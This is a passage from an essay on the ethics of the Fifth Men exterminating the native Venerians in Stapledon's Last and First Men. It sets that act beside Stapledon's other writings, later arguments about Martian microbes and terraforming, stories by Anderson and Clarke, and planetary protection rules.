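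Stapledon's account of a good life is even harder to reconcile with what the Fifth Men did. He said that people should try to feel and act appropriately towards everything in the universe, without prejudice in favour of themselves, their nation "or even the human species". The argument from necessity depends on that prejudice, unless something else shows that humans were more worth saving than the Venerians. He also scorned expansion for its own sake, and said that a species that only wanted to leave a big mark on the solar system was no different in principle from an urchin who sets fire to a heath.

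Stapledon had also become much keener on breeding new kinds of human beings for other planets, which the Fifth Men found repugnant. He suggested doing this for Mars and Venus, and hoped that the different peoples, living in their own ways, would enrich one another. This would not necessarily have saved the Venerians, though, because he still expected people to put oxygen into the air of Venus first.

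The lecture also casts doubt on the Fifth Men's failure to communicate. Stapledon told a questioner that no race could have senses utterly different from ours, because any creature that handles matter must perceive it and so must share some of our senses. He also thought that all sufficiently developed minds would eventually recognize the same ideal of community. The Venerians built and aimed weapons, so by this reasoning the Fifth Men should have been able to understand them eventually. Parrinder (2012) observes in *The Earth is My Footstool* that neither the superhumans of *Last and First Men* nor the alien worlds of Stapledon's later *Star Maker* are beyond human comprehension. The Venerians are an awkward exception. Stapledon may have changed his mind in the eighteen years between the novel and the lecture, or he may have made the Venerians unintelligible because the plot needed the talks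 to fail.

In the lecture, Stapledon wondered whether creatures might live on the energy of disintegrating atoms, perhaps inside the sun. He called this the wildest fantasy. He had already invented very similar creatures that lived in the sea on Venus, but he did not mention them or their extermination.

A Fifth Man could still find some support in the lecture. Stapledon said he could accept any form of life, however alien, as long as it was "orientated to the fundamental values". He also allowed that some races might be perverted, or obsessed with minor ends, and the human observers might well have put the Venerians in that class. And he regarded humanity as partly an instrument of what he called the spirit, meaning a life of fuller awareness, love and creative action. Someone who thinks that way might decide to save whichever species serves the spirit better. Stapledon did not draw that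 conclusion, and he asked for community with intelligent natives without making them prove their merit first.

However, Stapledon was not thinking about a case like the Fifth Men's. He believed that the other planets of the solar system probably had no intelligent inhabitants, and he never asked what humans should do if either they or the natives had to die. The closest he came was to say that if a superior race turned the Earth into a reservation, humanity would lose the will to live and die out. He did not say what people would be entitled to do to prevent this.

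### The peaceful worlds of Star Maker

Stapledon came closer to that choice in *Star Maker* (1937), a novel about the history of the universe. Its narrator leaves the Earth as a disembodied mind and gradually joins with the minds of aliens. Pak describes them eventually forming a single cosmic mind that looks for the maker of the universe. The story therefore depends on the kind of understanding that the Fifth Men and the Venerians never reached.

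In part of the story, empires spread through the galaxy, convinced that they bring a higher civilization to the planets they conquer. Some of the most advanced peaceful worlds refuse to submit or to fight. They believe that organizing for war would ruin what is best in them, so they let the invaders exterminate them. The empires continue until a telepathic people beyond their reach undermines them by influencing the minds of their populations.

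The peaceful worlds had a much better excuse for killing than the Fifth Men, since their attackers were guilty and had come to destroy them. If Stapledon could admire people who would rather die out than fight such an enemy, it is hard to believe he thought the Fifth Men were entitled to kill the Venerians, who had done nothing to endanger the Earth. The comparison is not perfect, because the peaceful worlds knew that other worlds like theirs would carry on what they cared about, while the Fifth Men knew of nobody who would.

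## Later arguments about settling worlds that may hold life

The real Venus has no ocean, and people who argue about settling other planets now mostly argue about Mars. If anything lives on Mars, it is almost certainly microbial, and hardly anyone thinks killing a microbe is as bad as killing a Venerian. But later writers have considered more carefully than the Fifth Men did whether living on a planet gives a creature, however simple, a claim to it.

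### Microbes and their planet

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Cosmos* (1980) that if there was life on Mars, humans should do nothing with the planet: "Mars then belongs to the Martians, even if the Martians are only microbes." People had misused the Earth so often that even asking what to do with Mars chilled him. He called a separate biology on a nearby world a treasure, and thought preserving it should come before any other use of Mars. The Marginalian's *Carl Sagan's Message to Mars Explorers, with a Gentle Warning* (2012) reprints the passage.

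This rejects the Fifth Men's argument from rank about as completely as possible, since no native could rank lower than a microbe. But Sagan doesn't explain why a microbe can own a planet, and his word "treasure" suggests he was also thinking of what Martian life would be worth to us.

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has tried to explain why microbes matter morally. In *The rights of microbes* (2004), he points out that higher life could not exist without microorganisms, because all food chains depend on them. He concedes that protecting individual microbes may be absurd, and asks for protection for their communities and ecosystems. Randolph and McKay (2011), in *Protecting and Expanding the Richness and Diversity of Life*, summarize his further argument that microbes have interests of a sort, since they reproduce, grow in preferred places, and swim towards food and away from harmful chemicals.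 Cockell thinks we owe them "biorespect". He has also written that their intrinsic worth is at least equal to that of any other species, a line quoted in Daily Nous' *The Prime Directive & Microbes*.

The food-chain argument applies poorly to Mars, because nothing on Earth depends on Martian microbes. The argument from interests does apply there, but it is weak. When a microbe swims away from a poison, we learn that the poison is bad for it, but not that anything matters to it.

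Cockell's practical advice is milder than his ranking. In *Planetary protection* (2005), he accepts that human explorers will inevitably contaminate Mars, and says this may be tolerable in some places as long as it doesn't destroy a microbial ecosystem. The Fifth Men's plan would have failed that test because it put oxygen into the whole ocean, long before they launched any submarines.

Christopher McKay, a NASA planetary scientist, goes further than Sagan. In The Conversation's *Do no harm to life on Mars*, the philosopher Kelly Smith, who disagrees, quotes him as saying that Martian life has a right to exist "even if its extinction would benefit the biota of Earth". McKay adds that humans would have to help that life become diverse and stable across the planet. He defended terraforming on these grounds in a debate that Space.com printed as *Terraforming Mars*, arguing for making Mars habitable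 for Martians. Donna Shirley introduced the debate by mentioning Stapledon's plan to electrolyze the sea of Venus.

Mars once had rivers and lakes but lost them when its climate changed. *The case for Mars terraforming research* mentions that one could therefore see warming the planet as environmental restoration. On this view, any surviving Martians would be a remnant in need of rescue. The Fifth Men also found a remnant, and McKay's principle would have obliged them to help it, but they took its decline as a reason why killing it mattered less.

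Randolph and McKay (the same McKay) admit that it would be hard to know how to assist alien life, and a warmer, wetter Mars might kill organisms adapted to a cold, dry one. The Fifth Men, though, at least knew what the natives of Venus were running out of.

### Smith's lifeboat

Smith calls the position of Sagan and McKay "Mariomania". He asks readers to suppose that Mars has only microbes, that scientists have studied them long enough to answer the most pressing questions, and that a project such as terraforming would destroy them but bring humanity a major benefit. He argues that humans have an especially high moral value, while it is unclear whether microbes have any of their own. He thinks we should look for a compromise, but choose humans if we have to choose. He also thinks that Sagan's rule would in practice forbid exploring Mars, since every visit carries some risk of contamination.

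This is the argument from rank again, and it is much more convincing here than it was on Venus, because Smith compares people with microbes, whereas the Fifth Men compared themselves with builders of cities. But Smith accepts a weaker justification than the Fifth Men gave. They said they would die out without Venus, while he requires only a large enough benefit, such as a second Earth.

Smith's reason for drawing the line where he does would probably have protected the Venerians. Randolph and McKay report that he holds that only rational beings have value in themselves. He imagines dying of thirst in a lifeboat with his son and his dog, Cleo, and concludes that Cleo must go overboard. Randolph and McKay agree, but ask what Smith would do if Cleo were his daughter. All three passengers would then be rational, and his principle wouldn't determine who should be saved. The same problem arises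 with the Fifth Men and the Venerians, unless somebody can show that a species can build mines and cities without being rational.

Randolph and McKay value every organism to some degree and propose that space exploration should aim to protect and expand the richness and diversity of life. They allow some killing, since people on Earth often have to kill other organisms to live, but they say any harm we do to life elsewhere is discretionary because we don't have to go there. Their "cosmic Golden Rule" is that we should treat inferior aliens as we would want superior ones to treat us. They ask readers to imagine powerful visitors reaching the Earth several billion years ago, when life here was just beginning, and carelessly ending it.

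The Fifth Men remembered the Martian invasion, so they hardly needed to imagine an alien invasion. They would have objected to the word "discretionary", because the moon was going to destroy Earth's life. The settlers also took many other species with them to Venus. Either Earth or Venus was going to lose nearly all its life whatever they did, and the goal of protecting diversity doesn't settle which. The Golden Rule gives a clearer answer, because few people would want superior aliens to exterminate humanity, even if the aliens had nowhere else to go.

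### The character of the settlers

These writers all ask what humans owe to the natives, while Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Melbourne, asks what sort of person would want to remake a planet. In *The Argument Against Terraforming Mars* (Nautilus, 2017), he says that native bacteria would give us some reason to leave Mars alone, but he is more interested in a lifeless Mars, and thinks terraforming even that would display two vices.

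The first is insensitivity to beauty. Mars has a volcano two and a half times as high as Everest and a canyon system about as long as the United States, and flowing water would transform the landscape. The second is hubris, which Sparrow finds in enthusiasts who look forward to godlike powers. He suggests we judge whether an ambition is excessive by how far we would fall if it failed, and says that people who haven't learned to look after the Earth have no business calling another planet home. Reason's *Does Mars Have Rights?* quotes an earlier article in which Sparrow called changing whole planets to suit ourselves "arrogant vandalism".

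Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer who founded the Mars Society to promote settlement, rejects concern for lifeless landscapes on the grounds that rocks have no rights. He says Michelangelo committed no crime against them by making statues. This is a good reply to the claim that terraforming wrongs the rocks, but it does not address Sparrow's criticism of the people doing the terraforming.

The Fifth Men fit his description badly. They dreaded living on Venus and took no pride in conquering it, and they had looked after the Earth well enough to create new wild species for it. The charge of hubris is stronger if the test is how far they fell, because their colony collapsed.

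Pak notes that Sparrow concedes terraforming may be permissible when human survival depends on it, and says that the Venus episode anticipates this. The concession would cover the first electrolysis stations, which the Fifth Men built on a planet they thought was empty. The concession is much harder to apply to their submarine fleet, because a person can reluctantly remake a landscape and still have a decent character, but this is harder to say of someone who kills every animal in an ocean, however sorry they are afterwards.

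### The people who might live there later

The Fifth Men killed for the sake of people who did not exist yet. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates how many such people there could be. He assumes that our local supercluster of galaxies has ten trillion stars and that ten billion people could live around each, which makes 10²³ people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster prevents more than ten trillion lives that would have been worth living.

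Bostrom thinks that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million. So he reckons that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is about the time the Fifth Men first thought they had.

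The paper does not discuss natives, and it mentions other civilizations only in a footnote, as a reason why some distant regions may already be taken. But Bostrom's reasoning can be roughly extended to natives. If the aim is to have as many worthwhile lives as possible, it shouldn't matter whose lives they are, so a Venerian's would count too. A civilization with trillions of stars to choose from would also lose almost nothing by leaving the inhabited planets alone, or by waiting until it had found out which ones they were.

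The Fifth Men believed they had no such choice. If humanity could survive only on Venus, then all the later human species were at stake, and their lives would outnumber those of the Venerians. Bostrom's reasoning therefore supports the argument from necessity even if the Venerians were the higher type. It also makes the dwindling radioactive matter relevant, though this proves little on most other views, because a people about to die out have few future lives to lose.

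That seems to me the best possible defence of the Fifth Men, and it depends on treating a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a life cut short.

Bostrom considers a view on which extinction is bad only for people who exist or will exist. On that view, the Fifth Men could have stopped having children and left the Venerians alone. He also grants that people who add non-utilitarian principles to the calculation may reach a different answer. A right not to be exterminated would be one such principle.

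The planetary scientist Ian Crawford is similarly enthusiastic about expansion and draws on Stapledon. In *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man*, Crawford (2012) largely agrees with the 1948 lecture about the purpose of colonization. On this view, people should try to increase human well-being, variety and understanding anyway, and other planets would give them more room to do it. He also agrees that spreading intelligence may matter to the universe as a whole, because the universe can become aware of itself only through thinking beings.

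Crawford says that others have since reached this last conclusion, "quite possibly influenced by Stapledon", and quotes Sagan, who wrote that we owe our survival to the cosmos as well as to ourselves. Sagan, who wanted to leave Mars to its microbes, therefore also thought that humans had a duty to survive. The two beliefs are compatible as long as humans can survive without settling Mars, but he would have had to give one of them up if he had faced the Fifth Men's choice about Venus.

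Crawford is certain that no other species in the solar system has an intelligence comparable to ours. He suspects the galaxy may be nearly empty of such species, since nobody seems to have colonized the Earth in billions of years, and he recommends settling uninhabited planets. But he doubts Stapledon's claim that all advanced minds would come to share the same values. He thinks minds that evolved separately might be too different to deal with one another, though he doesn't mention the Venerians, who would have been a good example.

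He suggests that the universe's self-awareness depends on having as many intelligent civilizations as possible, whether or not they are in touch with one another. By that measure, destroying one civilization to save another gains nothing unless the first was about to disappear anyway.

### "Sister Planet"

Poul Anderson's story "Sister Planet" (1959) also has an ocean on Venus, intelligent natives and a plan that would kill them. In Pak's summary, the natives are dolphin-like creatures, called cetoids by the humans, who trade valuable gems with a small research station. Most of the scientists doubt that the cetoids are intelligent, because nobody has managed to talk to them, they are playful, and they take no interest in books. The scientists also believe that intelligence evolves only where the environment changes quickly.

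The biologist Nat Hawthorne changes his mind when a cetoid he calls Oscar leads him to an underwater city. He can't tell what the buildings are for, but he finds them so beautiful that he is sure thinking beings made them. Then a geophysicist, Dykstra, works out how to make Venus habitable for humans. Hawthorne tells his colleagues about the city, and they give up the plan, which the Fifth Men never did. They also agree to hide the research, because they fear that an overcrowded Earth would accept the cetoids' extinction.

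Hawthorne expects someone else to make the same discovery eventually. So he blows up the station, killing everyone else there, and then shoots many cetoids to make the survivors distrust humans. With the gem trade ruined, people from Earth will have no reason to come back.

Unlike the Fifth Men, he kills members of both species to save the natives. He rejects the argument from rank, and the argument from necessity is weaker in his story because the Earth is miserable but not doomed. Yet he resembles the Fifth Men more than he would like. His attack on the cetoids, which Pak calls an echo of Stapledon's genocide, also kills creatures he loves, and he acts on his own forecast without asking them. He wonders "how much hate for one race can hide under love for another".

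I would still rather defend Hawthorne's aim than the Fifth Men's, because most of the cetoids survive.

His means are harder to defend, since his colleagues had already agreed to keep quiet. When he finds Oscar among the dead, he prays for God to exist and to make a hell for him. He never reaches the mood in which the Fifth Men called their killing right.

### Altering a planet before anyone knows what lives there

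Dykstra's colleagues heard about the natives in time, but the Fifth Men had already started their stations on Venus when they found natives there. This part of the episode most resembles a real problem, since spacecraft can carry microbes from Earth to a planet that may have undiscovered life of its own.

Pak also discusses Arthur C. Clarke's story "Before Eden" (1961), in which explorers on Venus discover a living carpet that blazes with colour under their lights. They are delighted with it, and leave some rubbish behind. The creature eats the rubbish, picks up germs from Earth and spreads them until all life on Venus is dead.

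The main legal safeguard is Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which requires countries to explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination". COSPAR, an international committee of space scientists, turns this into detailed guidance on planetary protection. Randolph and McKay explained in 2011 that harm, under this guidance, mainly meant harm to future research. For example, a microbe from Earth might ruin the search for Martian ones. In 2006 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a workshop on whether the rules should protect the planet as well as the science, and COSPAR held a first one in 2010. COSPAR's 2024 policy still lists protecting scientific investigation as a central aim, and is strictest about missions that look for life or enter places where microbes from Earth might multiply.

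Randolph and McKay would let unsterilized equipment land on the open surface of Mars, where they think ultraviolet light would kill anything from Earth or keep it dormant. They would require much more thorough sterilization for caves and underground water, and explorers who found an ecosystem there would first have to study it without touching it. McKay has also argued that exploration should be biologically reversible, so that people could remove whatever they had brought. Nobody could stop microbes that had begun to multiply in a Martian aquifer, whereas the Fifth Men could at least have turned off their stations.

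The evidence about life on Mars is inconclusive. In September 2025, NASA announced that its Perseverance rover had sampled a rock containing a possible sign of past life in an ancient river valley. The rock has organic carbon and spots of iron minerals that microbes on Earth can produce, but chemistry without life might produce them too, and the sample is still on Mars. Even if microbes made the spots, they lived billions of years ago. Anything alive today is probably deep underground, and an essay from the University of Arizona (2026) concludes that humans are very unlikely to destroy it if they are careful about where they build and explore. This assumption is more cautious than the Fifth Men's, and people can test it before they settle on Mars.

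They also have time to do so. Nobody has found intelligent natives on any other planet, and no falling moon forces humanity to leave Earth by a certain date. The Fifth Men had plenty of time too, but they started their stations without looking for life.
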